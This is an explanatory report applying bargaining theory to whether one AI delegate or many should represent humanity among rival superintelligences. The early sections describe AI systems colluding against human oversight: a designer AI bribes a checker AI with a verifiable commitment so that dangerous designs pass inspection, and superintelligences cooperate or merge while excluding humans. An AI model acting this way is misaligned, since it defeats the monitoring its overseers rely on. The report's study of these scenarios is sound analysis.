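# Should humanity be represented by one AI or by many in bargaining among superintelligences?

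## What would it mean for AI to represent humanity among superintelligences?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including negotiation. Some people who study this expect several superintelligences to arrive at around the same time, built by different groups and with different goals. They would compete for energy, land and computing hardware, and since fighting is wasteful, they would have good reason to make deals instead. It is much less clear that humans would be included in those deals. One proposal is to have AIs that are loyal to humans bargain for them. A single AI could represent everyone, or nations, firms and movements could each send their own.

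### Why humans might have no seat

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this worry in entries 34 and 35 of "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Entry 34 is a reply to people who hope that having many superintelligences would keep humanity safe. If there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, Yudkowsky writes, the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". One reason he gives is that humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

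Code matters so much because a promise to deliver later is useful only to a party that can tell whether it will be kept. If one AI can inspect another's code and see that it will reward help and only help, the first has reason to help, and the second has reason to be the kind of system that gives the reward. A human looking at the same code can't tell the honest system from one that would cheat. The human's decision to help therefore doesn't depend on which system is asking, so an honest AI gets no more help than a dishonest one.

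In entry 35, Yudkowsky extends this to proposals to keep AIs in check by playing them off against each other. He expects these to fail once the AIs can reason about each other's code, because a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs tiny machines, and humans rely on another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to catch anything dangerous. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. The humans then see a design that passed inspection.

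In the extreme case the AIs merge, binding themselves to act as a single agent with an agreed mix of their goals. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post written partly in reply to the two entries, accepts that AIs will probably cooperate more with each other than with humans, but doubts that they would fully merge quickly, because an AI's values may not fit into an explicit utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) and other AIs may be unsure which code it is really running. The post compares humans left out of this cooperation to cats, which have done well at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care but have no say when humans arrange with one another to have them spayed.

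On a more optimistic view, humans could do tolerably well without being represented. Thompson (2025) modelled a superintelligence that wants to acquire things and found that, under fairly weak conditions, it refrains from taking everything. If humans can flee to a competitor, the AIs have to treat them well enough to keep them. A monopolist benefits from what humans will continue to produce, and an AI with no long-term stake still does better by trading than by stealing if humans can withhold future output. All of these mechanisms depend on human output, so they should weaken as AIs become able to produce whatever humans would have made. Even if the AIs treated humans well, humans would still have no say in the AIs' decisions.

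### Sending AIs to the table

On Yudkowsky's account, humans are shut out of the bargaining because they lack an ability that an AI working for them might have. Such an AI could read the other systems' code, show them its own, and make commitments they could verify. It would be a delegate, meaning a superintelligence that is loyal to some or all humans and bargains for them. A delegate's principal is the person, group or institution it acts for. A rival is a superintelligence that takes part in the bargaining but is loyal to no humans.

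A delegate in this sense has the authority to act on its own while the person watches. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in three-player bargaining games, distinguishes delegates from advisors, which propose moves that the person can veto, and coaches, which criticise moves that the person has thought of. Only a delegate avoids the problem in entry 34, because a human who had to approve each commitment would again have to judge code that no human can judge.

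The rest of this report assumes that humans can build AIs that are loyal to them, and that those AIs are roughly as capable as their rivals. Most of the points on Yudkowsky's list are arguments against the first assumption. The report keeps both assumptions because the choice between one delegate and many arises only if they hold.

### One delegate or several

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation by the number of humans handing over a task and the number of AIs receiving it, with the humans listed first. In single/single delegation, the case that most safety research had studied at the time, one person instructs one AI. In single/multi delegation, one person instructs several AIs. The two cases that matter for representing humanity are multi/single, in which many people share one AI, and multi/multi, in which many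 people rely on many AIs.

A "single" human in this scheme can also be an institution, provided it is united and organised enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition. This matters for any plan in which each faction (a part of humanity with its own delegate, such as a nation or a firm) sends its own AI, because a country whose citizens disagree about what to ask for is itself a multi/single case.

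Critch and Krueger also argue that single/single arrangements don't last. Once one party has a powerful AI that does what it is told, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it once they see how much is at stake. Both pressures increase the number of principals. There is also pressure toward more AIs, because the creators can make money by selling copies and competing groups will try to reproduce what they have seen working. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. If they are right, all of humanity would have a single delegate only if people deliberately set one up and then kept it the only one.

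Many delegates can serve people badly as a group even if each is loyal to the person it represents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formally models people who each hand their decisions to a machine. It distinguishes failures of control, where a machine doesn't serve its own principal well, from failures of cooperation, where the machines serve their principals badly as a group. In its opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Suppose each car's objective exactly matches its passenger's. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and slow each other down. The passengers average 3 units of benefit, but would have averaged 4 if the cars had taken different roads. The paper shows that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large in other games, even when every machine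 is perfectly loyal and competent.

Cars that could bargain might toss a coin for use of the motorway, and superintelligent delegates could presumably coordinate at least that well. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls the choice between one AI and several "a real dilemma". Several AIs with different owners would value outcomes differently, and each might know most about the part of the world its owner controlled. Competition between them could end very badly for at least some humans. They might realise that they had to cooperate to protect their own people, and so pool their knowledge and negotiate a common utility function. This resembles the merging that Yudkowsky fears, except that it would serve humans, though whether delegates could count on it is a separate question. Hibbard worried that nobody can predict with confidence how such a group would behave.

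A single system avoids that problem, but Hibbard sees it as holding absolute power over humanity, which creates an enormous temptation to abuse that power. He added that a single system might not be achievable even if it were the better choice. Competing companies and nations may fail to agree on one, and those barely able to build a superintelligence may cut corners on its ethics rather than go without one.

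The number of AIs that bargain for humanity doesn't determine how many people they serve. Hibbard writes an AI's goal as a weighted sum, u = Σ c(d)·u_d, where u_d is the value that person d places on an outcome and the weights c(d) add up to one. With equal weights, the AI serves everybody alike. With weights proportional to shareholdings, it serves a company's owners, and with all the weight on one person, it serves only that person. A single AI with very unequal weights could therefore be called humanity's representative while actually representing a board of directors.

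### A delegate need not be a ruler

The single AI with absolute power in Hibbard's dilemma would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. Bostrom argues that a singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, but that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

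A single delegate needs neither of these powers. It speaks for humans to outsiders, just as an ambassador can negotiate a treaty without running the police at home. It also can't be a singleton as long as it faces rivals of equal strength. Bostrom makes the same point about a world government, which would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

In practice, the line between an envoy and a singleton can blur. Suppose the delegate promises its rivals that no human will build a certain weapon. If governments enforce that promise, the delegate remains an envoy, but if the delegate enforces it, it gains much of the control that Bostrom describes, and Hibbard's fear of abuse applies in full. The bargain itself could also produce a singleton. If the superintelligences merged, as entry 35 suggests they could, the resulting agent might answer to nobody, and humans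 would depend on whatever weight their delegates had won for them in its goals.

### How a bargain divides things

Bargaining theory addresses how much weight that would be. In its basic case, two parties can both do better by agreeing than by going their own ways, but they disagree about which agreement to make. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no deal, and the gain from agreement is whatever a deal gives them beyond that.

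Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences should expect to get. He put each party's preferences on a numerical scale and set three requirements. The parties never settle on a deal if another available deal is better for both. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice. And if their positions are symmetric, they gain equally. Nash proved that only one rule fits these assumptions: the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, where each party's gain is measured from what it would get without a deal. The units don't matter, because doubling one party's numbers doubles every product and so doesn't change which deal has the largest one.

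Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to humans and AIs a model that political scientists use to explain wars. Two parties want the same pot of resources. Fighting gives each a chance at the whole pot but uses up resources, while a deal gives each a guaranteed share and destroys nothing. Suppose the pot holds 100 units, each worth the same to whoever gets it. A human delegate would win a war with probability 30 per cent, and each side would use up 10 units fighting. The disagreement point is then 20 for the delegate (30 minus 10) and 60 for the rival (70 minus 10). A deal saves the 20 units that war would use up. Nash's rule gives the delegate 30 and the rival 70, so each gains 10 and the product of the gains is 100. A split of 35 to 65 would mean gains of 15 and 5, and a product of only 75.

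Now suppose the human side would lose 20 in the war instead of 10. The delegate's disagreement point drops to 10, and because it has more to lose if the talks fail, its share under the rule drops from 30 to 25, even though no war takes place. Nash's paper dealt with the case in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. When the parties can hurt each other, the rule still gives each one's share for any fixed disagreement point, but each has a motive to make that point worse for the other before the talks begin.

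Goldstein confines the model to AIs of roughly human power. He thinks it doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. Applying the model to delegates therefore requires the assumption that they can match their rivals. In Goldstein's account, deals fail even between equals when the parties disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep to the terms, especially while their relative power is shifting. Systems that can read each other's code might have less trouble with both problems, which gives humans another reason to want such a system on their side.

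Nash's bargaining rule takes no account of need or of how many people a party represents. It treats a delegate for eight billion humans the same as a machine whose goal is to get staples. The usual extension to more than two parties maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with one factor for each party, so the division can depend on whether humans bargain as one party or several.

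## Does a side gain or lose by bargaining as one?

People often unite to get more from a negotiation, as workers do when they form a trade union. In bargaining theory, whether uniting helps depends mainly on whose consent a deal needs. If everyone must consent, a side that unites usually gets less than its members would have got separately.

### When every party has a veto

Under a unanimity rule, every party can veto a deal. Suppose that two delegates for humanity and one rival can share a gain of one unit, and that all three get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule picks the split that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Here that is an equal split, so each party gets 1/3 and the two delegates together get 2/3. If the delegates unite, there are only two parties and each gets 1/2, so humanity loses a sixth of the total gain.

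The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in a 1977 book that people can do worse in a coalition than alone, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox. If every party gets an equal share, m delegates facing k rivals get m/(m + k) between them, while a single delegate gets 1/(1 + k). Against twenty rivals, one delegate gets 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and five delegates get 5/25, or 20 per cent. Eight billion delegates, one for each living person, would get almost everything. It is hard to believe any rival would accept that, so we later consider who decides how many parties there are.

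Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extended Nash's rule to groups. They treat a group as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. They apply Nash's rule first to divide the gain between the groups, and then to divide each group's share among its members. In the example above, the rival would get 1/2 and each of the united delegates 1/4, compared with 1/3 if they had bargained separately. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, proved that several other solutions economists had proposed for groups give the same result in problems of this kind, so the paradox isn't limited to this formula.

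Chae and Heidhues explain the loss by saying that players who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which helps everyone outside the merger. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines this right as the right to make a proposal. In this model, a coalition is chosen at random to propose, and the others vote on its proposal. If anyone rejects it, the players may get another round, or the proposing coalition may have to leave with only what its members could get alone. Proposing is valuable because the proposer can offer the others only what they expect from carrying on and keep the rest. In the usual version of the model, every coalition is equally likely to propose, so two delegates facing one rival make two thirds of the proposals if they stay separate but only half if they unite.

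Vidal-Puga then made a coalition's chance of proposing proportional to its size. The united pair again makes two thirds of the proposals, and each member gets 1/3, as before. On this account, humans lose by uniting when they give up their members' separate turns to propose, and they could avoid the loss if the rules let them keep those turns.

Allies can also agree on how to share what they win and still bargain individually. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai reports an earlier result with Naoki Watanabe that players splitting a dollar under such an agreement get the same shares as if they had formed no coalition. The paradox therefore arises only when the coalition acts as a single player. In Imai's own example, one player values every extra cent equally, and two others value extra money less the more they have. Nash's rule gives the first player 1/2 and the others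 1/4 each. If the other two appoint a single representative, their combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The pair can do much better with a contract that changes how one of them bargains. Under Imai's contract, one member's payment rises with the square of what the pair wins. This offsets the member's declining interest in extra money, making that member a tougher negotiator. Both members still take part in the bargaining, and their combined share rises to 2/3. The partner who didn't propose the contract may be no better off, because the proposer can take most of the benefit.

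Similarly, firms that merge may earn less than they did separately, a finding by Salant, Switzer and Reynolds that Cave (1980) took up in *Losses Due to Merger*. In a simple textbook market with three identical firms, no costs and a price equal to one minus total output, each firm earns 1/16, so two of them earn 1/8 together. If those two merge, the new firm and its remaining competitor earn 1/9 each. The merged firm earns less than the pair did because, when it cuts output to raise the price, its competitor produces more.

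How much a side loses from the paradox depends on what the parties could get without a deal. In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, a single delegate got 30, which was its disagreement point of 20 plus half of the 20 units that a deal saved. If the humans had sent two delegates who bargained separately, each with a disagreement point of 10, the three parties would have shared the saving equally and the humans would have got 33.3 in total.

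That advantage of 3.3 units could easily disappear if a divided side fought less well. Each percentage-point drop in the humans' chance of victory lowers their disagreement point by one unit and raises the rival's by one. If division reduced their chance from 30 to 25 per cent, their two delegates would get 28.3 units between them, less than the humans would get by uniting.

### When a majority is enough

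Hart's *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* distinguishes pure bargaining, in which the parties either all agree or get their disagreement point, from coalitional bargaining, in which smaller groups can also achieve something. Majority voting is a simple case of the second kind. Suppose three equal parties divide one unit by majority vote, and two of them are delegates of the same side. If the delegates vote as one, they can take the whole unit. If they vote separately, each might do better by joining the rival, and any two of the three could end up sharing the unit.

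Economists often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, to estimate what each party can expect in such cases. To calculate it, they imagine the parties entering a room one at a time. They credit each party with the amount its arrival adds to what the parties in the room can secure without those still outside. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

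The Shapley value gives each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could join. When three equal voters decide by majority, the second to join completes the majority and gets credit for the whole unit. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so two separate delegates have a combined value of 2/3. If they unite, their value is 1, because they already form a majority. Under the unanimity rule, the last party to join gets all the credit, and the Shapley value gives the same equal shares as Nash's rule.

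Now suppose there are two delegates and three rivals, each with one vote. A majority takes three votes, so the third party to arrive gets the credit. Each of the five is third in 1/5 of the orders, so the two delegates have a combined value of 2/5. If they unite and keep both votes, there are four parties. The pair completes a majority if it arrives second or third, when one or two votes are already in. If it arrives first, it has only its own two votes, and if it arrives last, the rivals already have three. It gets the credit in half of the orders, so uniting raises the humans' value from 2/5 to 1/2.

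This increase depends on the united delegate keeping both votes. If the rules gave it only one, it would be one of four equal voters, and the humans' value would drop to 1/4. The advantage of uniting may also be small in a larger negotiation. With five delegates and twenty rivals, a majority needs 13 votes. Five separate delegates have a combined value of 5/25, or 20 per cent. A united delegate with five votes completes the majority when eight to twelve rivals arrive before it, which gives it a value of 5/21, or 23.8 per cent.

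The rivals can also unite. In the example with two delegates and three rivals, suppose the delegates form a pair and so do two of the rivals. Any two of the three resulting parties have a majority, so each party has a value of 1/3, and the humans are worse off than when everyone was separate. Dissolving their own pair would not help the humans, because each delegate would then have 1/6, which is still 1/3 in total. If all three rivals united, the humans would get nothing, whether or not their delegates were united.

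### When delegates can replace each other

Most negotiations have no voting rule, and their outcome depends on what the parties can achieve without one another. Suppose the rival's deals with both delegates would create a total gain of 1, while a deal with only one delegate would create a gain of r, between 0 and 1. The rival can gain nothing alone, and the delegates can gain nothing without the rival. If the rival needs a launch site and two countries each have a good one, r is close to 1. If it needs a launch site from one country and fuel from the other, r is close to 0.

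The Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could enter the room, can be used to work out when the delegates should unite. Three parties can enter in six orders. A delegate adds nothing if it arrives before the rival. It adds r if it arrives after the rival but before the other delegate, which happens in one order, and 1 − r if it arrives last, which happens in two. Its average is therefore (r + 2(1 − r))/6, or (2 − r)/6, and the two delegates together get (2 − r)/3. If they unite, there are two parties that each need the other, and the delegates together get 1/2. This is more than (2 − r)/3 when r is greater than 1/2, so the delegates gain by uniting only in that case.

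A deal with one delegate creates r, and adding the other creates a further 1 − r. If r is above 1/2, the second delegate adds less than the first, so the two can partly replace each other. If they can replace each other completely, r is 1 and separate delegates get only 1/3 in total. If the rival can do nothing without both, r is 0 and they get 2/3, as under the unanimity rule.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, found that any two players gain by uniting if the presence of the other players reduces their complementarity, and lose if it increases it. Their complementarity is what they add together minus the sum of what each adds alone. The delegates in the example can't gain anything without the rival, so their complementarity is zero in its absence. In its presence, they add 1 together and r each alone, so their complementarity is 1 − 2r. This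 is below zero when r is above 1/2, so the delegates then gain by uniting.

Segal also divides a merger into two effects, which show where the gain and the loss come from. The first, exclusion, lets one delegate withhold the other's cooperation. Suppose that delegate B arrives first, the rival second and delegate A last. If the delegates bargain separately, B and the rival can create r before A arrives, and the rival gets credit for it. If A can keep B out of any deal until A is present, the delegates get that credit instead. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so exclusion is worth r/6 to them.

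The other effect is inclusion, which lets one delegate bring the other's cooperation from the start. If A arrives first, the rival second and B last, B would normally get credit for the final 1 − r. Once A brings B along, the rival arrives last and gets credit for everything, so the delegates lose (1 − r)/6 on average. The net effect of uniting is (2r − 1)/6, which equals 1/2 minus (2 − r)/3. Uniting stops the rival from settling with one delegate alone, but it gives up the advantage a delegate has when its consent is the last one needed.

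Whether two players gain or lose by uniting against a third can depend on what they know about each other, as in an example that Vidal-Puga takes from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. Each of the two can make 1 alone. If they know everything relevant about each other, they can make 2.5 together without the third player, and uniting raises each player's expected payoff from about 1.22 to 1.25. If private information prevents them from cooperating fully, they can make only 2 together, and uniting lowers each player's expected payoff from about 1.135 to 1.125.

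Segal's condition explains both results. With the third player present, the pair's complementarity is 1/8 in both cases. Without the third player, it is 1/2 under full information and zero under private information, so the third player's presence reduces it in the first case and increases it in the second. If the pair could keep both turns to propose, as in Vidal-Puga's modified model, uniting would benefit them even under private information, giving each about 1.167.

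Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, reached a similar conclusion about labour. In their model, a firm bargains with two groups of workers, which decide beforehand whether to organise jointly or separately. They form a joint union if the firm can substitute one group for the other, and separate unions if the groups complement each other in production. Two crews of drivers who can cover each other's routes would therefore do better bargaining together. An airline's pilots and mechanics might get more separately, because the airline needs both to fly.

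The Shapley value can also result from ordinary bargaining, where nobody enters a room in random order. *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries* (Inderst and Wey, 2003) describes one-to-one negotiations between suppliers and buyers that divide an industry's profits according to the Shapley value. As before, whether suppliers gain by merging depends on whether their products are substitutes or complements.

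The same reasoning extends to more delegates. Suppose five delegates face one rival, which needs deals with n of them to create the whole gain. The rival is equally likely to arrive in any of six positions, and it gets the credit if at least n delegates have already arrived. Five separate delegates therefore get n/6 of the gain between them, while a united delegate gets 1/2 whatever n is.

| Delegates the rival needs | Five separate delegates, in total | One united delegate |
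|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |

Separate delegates who can replace each other may do even worse than the Shapley value suggests. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) studies a seller who bargains with buyers one at a time and trades with only some of them. If two buyers each value the good at 1 and the seller needs only one of them, the paper's formula gives a very patient seller the full value of 1. Two fully replaceable delegates in the buyers' position would get nothing, compared with 1/3 together under the Shapley value.

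In all these examples, the delegates bargain with the same rival. If they negotiate separately with different rivals, uniting can help for another reason. Chae and Heidhues showed in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* that two players on the same side of two independent markets can gain bargaining power by combining. Their main example is cable television, where a company that runs the cable systems in two areas may get better terms from broadcasters than two separate companies would.

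The examples also assume that the rival needs at least one delegate. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which twenty superintelligences cooperate without humans, is much less favourable to the humans. Suppose that the rivals act together and can secure 0.9 without either delegate, 0.97 with one and 1 with both. The first delegate adds 0.07 and the second adds 0.03, so the humans gain by uniting, but their combined share rises only from about 4.3 to 5 per cent of the total. It is small either way because the rivals can secure most of the total without them.

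These calculations are much less reliable than the ones for pure bargaining. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists still lack a widely applicable account of how a group divides a gain when smaller groups within it could also walk away. The Shapley value is one answer, but a different bargaining procedure can give a very different one, as in Abreu and Manea's model. Under both approaches, though, replaceable delegates are in a weak position if they bargain separately.

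### Could humans gain by sending more delegates?

If a unanimity rule gives humans 4.8 per cent with one delegate against twenty rivals and 20 per cent with five, both sides seem to have a strong reason to send as many delegates as possible. If each of the twenty rivals also split into five, there would be a hundred of them, and the five human delegates would get 5/105, which is 4.8 per cent again. AIs can be copied, so neither side would have an obvious place to stop.

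A bargaining rule that favors larger coalitions can reward members who contribute nothing. Vidal-Puga gives the example of two players who share one unit only if both agree, and who therefore get 1/2 each. One of them then forms a coalition with a third player who has nothing to offer. If every member keeps a turn to propose, the coalition gets 2/3 of the unit, including 1/12 of the unit for the third player. Vidal-Puga argues that this may be realistic, since someone who has to check with a husband or wife before agreeing gives the other party two people to persuade. Among superintelligences, the same rule would reward whichever side could add the most members, even if those members contributed nothing.

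Democracies would face a similar problem if computer programs could vote. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that humans could make exact duplicates of themselves. They expect that constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by making the most "voting-clones". For example, anyone who made copies might have to share a single vote with them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that limiting the political power of illegally made copies could reduce the incentive to make them.

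A bargaining rule could use the same remedy. Nash's rule has a weighted form, which raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. When the parties divide a fixed gain that they all value in proportion to their share, each gets a share proportional to its weight. Suppose the human side must divide a weight of 1 among its delegates. Two delegates with a weight of 1/2 each, facing a rival with a weight of 1, get 1/4 of the gain each. One delegate with the whole weight gets 1/2. The humans therefore neither gain nor lose by uniting, and the rival can't gain by copying itself if its copies must also share its weight.

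Choosing the weights is difficult. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) started from several possible requirements for a group bargaining rule, including consistency, and derived a family of rules in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of zero or more. When α is 0, all groups have equal power regardless of size, and the joint-bargaining paradox applies in full. When α is 1, power is proportional to the number of members, so two people who unite against a third still get 2/3. They lose by uniting if α is below 1 and gain if it is above 1, getting 4/5 when α is 2.

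This family of rules doesn't determine who counts as a member. If every human counted and a rival counted as one, a rule based on numbers would give humanity nearly everything, even if it had a single delegate. The rival would have strong reason to reject such a rule, or to make eight billion copies of itself and demand that they count too. Weights based on military strength or computing power would be harder to manipulate by copying, since two copies that share the same computers have no more computing power than one. Humanity's share would then depend on how much of the world's military strength or computing power it controlled, and the number of delegates it sent would matter only if uniting made it stronger or weaker.

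Whether additional delegates can act as separate parties also depends on whom they serve. If two delegates are loyal to exactly the same people, one that threatens to block a deal benefiting the other is threatening the people it serves, so the two in effect have one set of interests and one veto. A rival that can read their code would presumably see this. Delegates for two different countries could act separately, because each may be willing to hold up a deal that the other badly wants.

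Imai's paper describes a partial exception, which arises when a contract ties two players' payments together. One of them may then accept every offer that the other would accept, so only the tougher player's refusals matter. The result is essentially the same as in a two-party negotiation if the first player to reject an offer makes the next one, but the number of players still affects the outcome if the next proposer is chosen at random. Two delegates with the same interests could therefore gain from an extra seat if it gave them an extra chance to propose, even though it gave them no extra veto.

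Extra seats are most likely to help when each delegate controls something the others can't do without. If a treaty banning a weapon would fail unless every country able to build it took part, each of those countries has a veto, whether or not the rules grant it one. The rivals can't cancel that advantage by copying themselves unless the copies can also build the weapon independently. If the rivals can get what they need from any one of several countries, each country's right to refuse is worth little unless the others refuse too.

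## How could a rival exploit divisions among human delegates?

A rival that faces several delegates can choose which to approach, in what order, and what to tell each about the others. The most direct tactic is to make a separate deal with some delegates that leaves out the rest. The rival can also make delegates bid against each other, back a weak faction against a strong one, or encourage distrust. These tactics can work even on perfectly loyal delegates, because each is loyal only to its own principal.

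### Buying agreement one delegate at a time

Suppose a rival wants two delegates to give up their claims to the minerals in the asteroid belt. If both refuse, each keeps a claim worth 10 units to its principal. If only one refuses, it can't defend its claim properly, so its claim is worth only 2. A delegate that accepts loses its claim and gets whatever the rival pays. If the two were united, they would demand at least 20 in total.

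The rival can win over both delegates separately by offering them a total of about 12. It offers the first delegate just over 10, which is more than that delegate would get by refusing, whatever the second delegate does. The second delegate can see that the first will accept. It therefore expects to get only 2 if it refuses, so it accepts an offer of just over 2. Neither delegate has made a mistake or betrayed its principal. The first deal weakens the second delegate's position, but the first delegate has no reason to take that into account.

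Economists call this method divide and conquer. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied one party that contracts separately with many others, when each contract affects those who haven't signed it. Segal asked what changes if this party can't steer the others towards the outcome it prefers, or can't offer them different terms. In the asteroid example, a rival under both restrictions would have to offer each delegate just over 10 to be sure of success, which brings the total back to about 20. Without either restriction, it could offer each delegate just over 2 and convince each that the other was about to accept, for a total of about 4.

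The total a rival must offer when it makes equal offers therefore depends on how much the delegates trust each other. If a delegate thinks the other will accept with probability q, it expects 10 − 8q from refusing. At even odds, the rival must offer each delegate just over 6, so the total is about 12, the same as with unequal offers. Unequal offers require a smaller total than equal ones if each delegate thinks the other is more likely to refuse than accept, and a larger total if each thinks the other is more likely to accept. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan (2025) proved a general version of this result. For a large class of such problems, divide and conquer is the best scheme for a buyer that is sufficiently pessimistic about how the sellers will coordinate.

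The order of the offers matters too. Suppose the second delegate would keep 6 rather than 10 if both refused, and still 2 if it refused alone. The rival pays 6 + 2 = 8 if it starts with that delegate and 10 + 2 = 12 if it starts with the other. Chan similarly found that when people contribute to something that benefits everyone, the buyer first approaches those who value it least, however important their contributions are. A rival would therefore tend to begin with the faction that has the least to gain from human unity.

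With more delegates, the total the rival must offer depends on how quickly their alliance weakens. Suppose there are five, and each keeps 10 if all refuse, so a united side would demand at least 50. The rival approaches them in turn and offers each slightly more than it would keep if it refused after the earlier ones had accepted.

| How the alliance weakens | Approximate offers, in order | Total |
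|---|---|---|
| It holds until only one delegate remains | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 42 |
| It weakens steadily | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 30 |
| It collapses when the first delegate leaves | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 18 |

A delegate that the rival needs is in a strong position, as the previous section showed. But when delegates depend on one another, the rival can win them over with small concessions, because the first to leave ruins the position of all the rest.

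Some of these deals destroy value. If the two asteroid claims are worth only 15 to the rival, it would never buy them from a united side that wanted 20, but it can still buy them separately for a total of 12. The rival gains 3 and the humans lose 8, so together they are 5 worse off. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, traced this kind of waste to how public one-to-one contracts change what the other parties would get by refusing.

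The rival can do even better if each offer depends on what the other delegate does. It could promise each delegate just over 10 for accepting alone, but just over 2 if both accept. Each delegate then does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and the rival pays only about 4 in total. Chan notes that in most such models these offers would let the buyer take everything the sellers stood to gain, but that many real buyers can't make them. Superintelligences that can verify one another's commitments might be able to make them easily.

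The model assumes that delegates can only take or leave the rival's offers, but delegates as capable as the rival would haggle, which makes the tactic less effective. If the second delegate's claim is worth 12 to the rival, Nash's rule gives that delegate 7 after the first has sold, rather than 2. It would have got 11 if the first delegate had refused to sell, so haggling recovers only part of the loss.

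Secrecy can also defeat the tactic. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when they are public, but not when they are private and an agent who gets a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. In the example, the second delegate accepts 2 only because it knows about the offer of 10. The ability to read a rival's commitments gets delegates into the negotiation, but it would also let them see such offers, which exposes them to the tactic.

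*Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, by Spier and Che, models a more familiar case, in which a defendant makes settlement offers to several plaintiffs and going to court has a fixed cost. Suppose two plaintiffs have claims worth 10 each and a trial costs 12, whether one or both of them sue. Together they would gain 8, but neither would sue alone. The defendant can offer one plaintiff just over 4 and the other almost nothing. Spier and Che found that plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and that the problem gets worse when there are more of them or when the defendant approaches them one at a time. However, more cases settle and the parties spend less on litigation, so a divided side may avoid conflict but get poor terms.

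### The Treaty of Fort Wayne

In September 1809, William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, negotiated the Treaty of Fort Wayne with leaders of the Delaware, Potawatomi, Miami and Eel River peoples. He later obtained the consent of the Wea and the Kickapoo in separate deals. Through these agreements, the United States bought nearly three million acres of Native American land. The treaty gave the Delaware, Miami and Potawatomi 500 dollars a year each. The Miami had a strong claim to much of the land and were reluctant to sell, but the Potawatomi, who had a weaker claim and wanted the payments, pressed them to agree.

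The Miami seem to have seen the danger. Another article of the treaty recognised that they and the Delaware had equal rights to the land along the White River, and barred either from selling it without the other's consent. This veto applied only to that land.

Tecumseh, a Shawnee leader who was building an alliance of many nations, wanted a unanimity rule for all land sales. At a meeting with Harrison in August 1810, he argued that the land belonged to all the nations in common and that no single one could sell any of it. By that argument, the leaders who signed had no right to sell. Harrison replied that they were separate nations with separate languages, and that each could sell what it owned.

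Tecumseh could not make the United States accept this rule. Harrison's troops burned the alliance's main town in November 1811, and Tecumseh died in battle in 1813. The parallel with delegates is imperfect because the United States was so much stronger than the nations it dealt with that they might have lost the land even if all of them had refused.

### Bidding delegates down and backing the weaker side

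When a rival needs only one of several delegates to agree, it can ask each to beat the others' terms. This competition is especially harmful when a deal puts everyone at risk. Suppose a rival wants to run an experiment in one of two countries, and the danger would do each country harm equal to losing 3 units of money, wherever the experiment takes place. A single delegate representing both countries would refuse any payment below 6 units. But if each country has its own delegate, a delegate that expects the other to agree will see its country endangered anyway, so it gains from hosting the experiment for any payment above zero. The rival could ask for weaker inspections instead of offering less money, and each delegate would have the same reason to agree.

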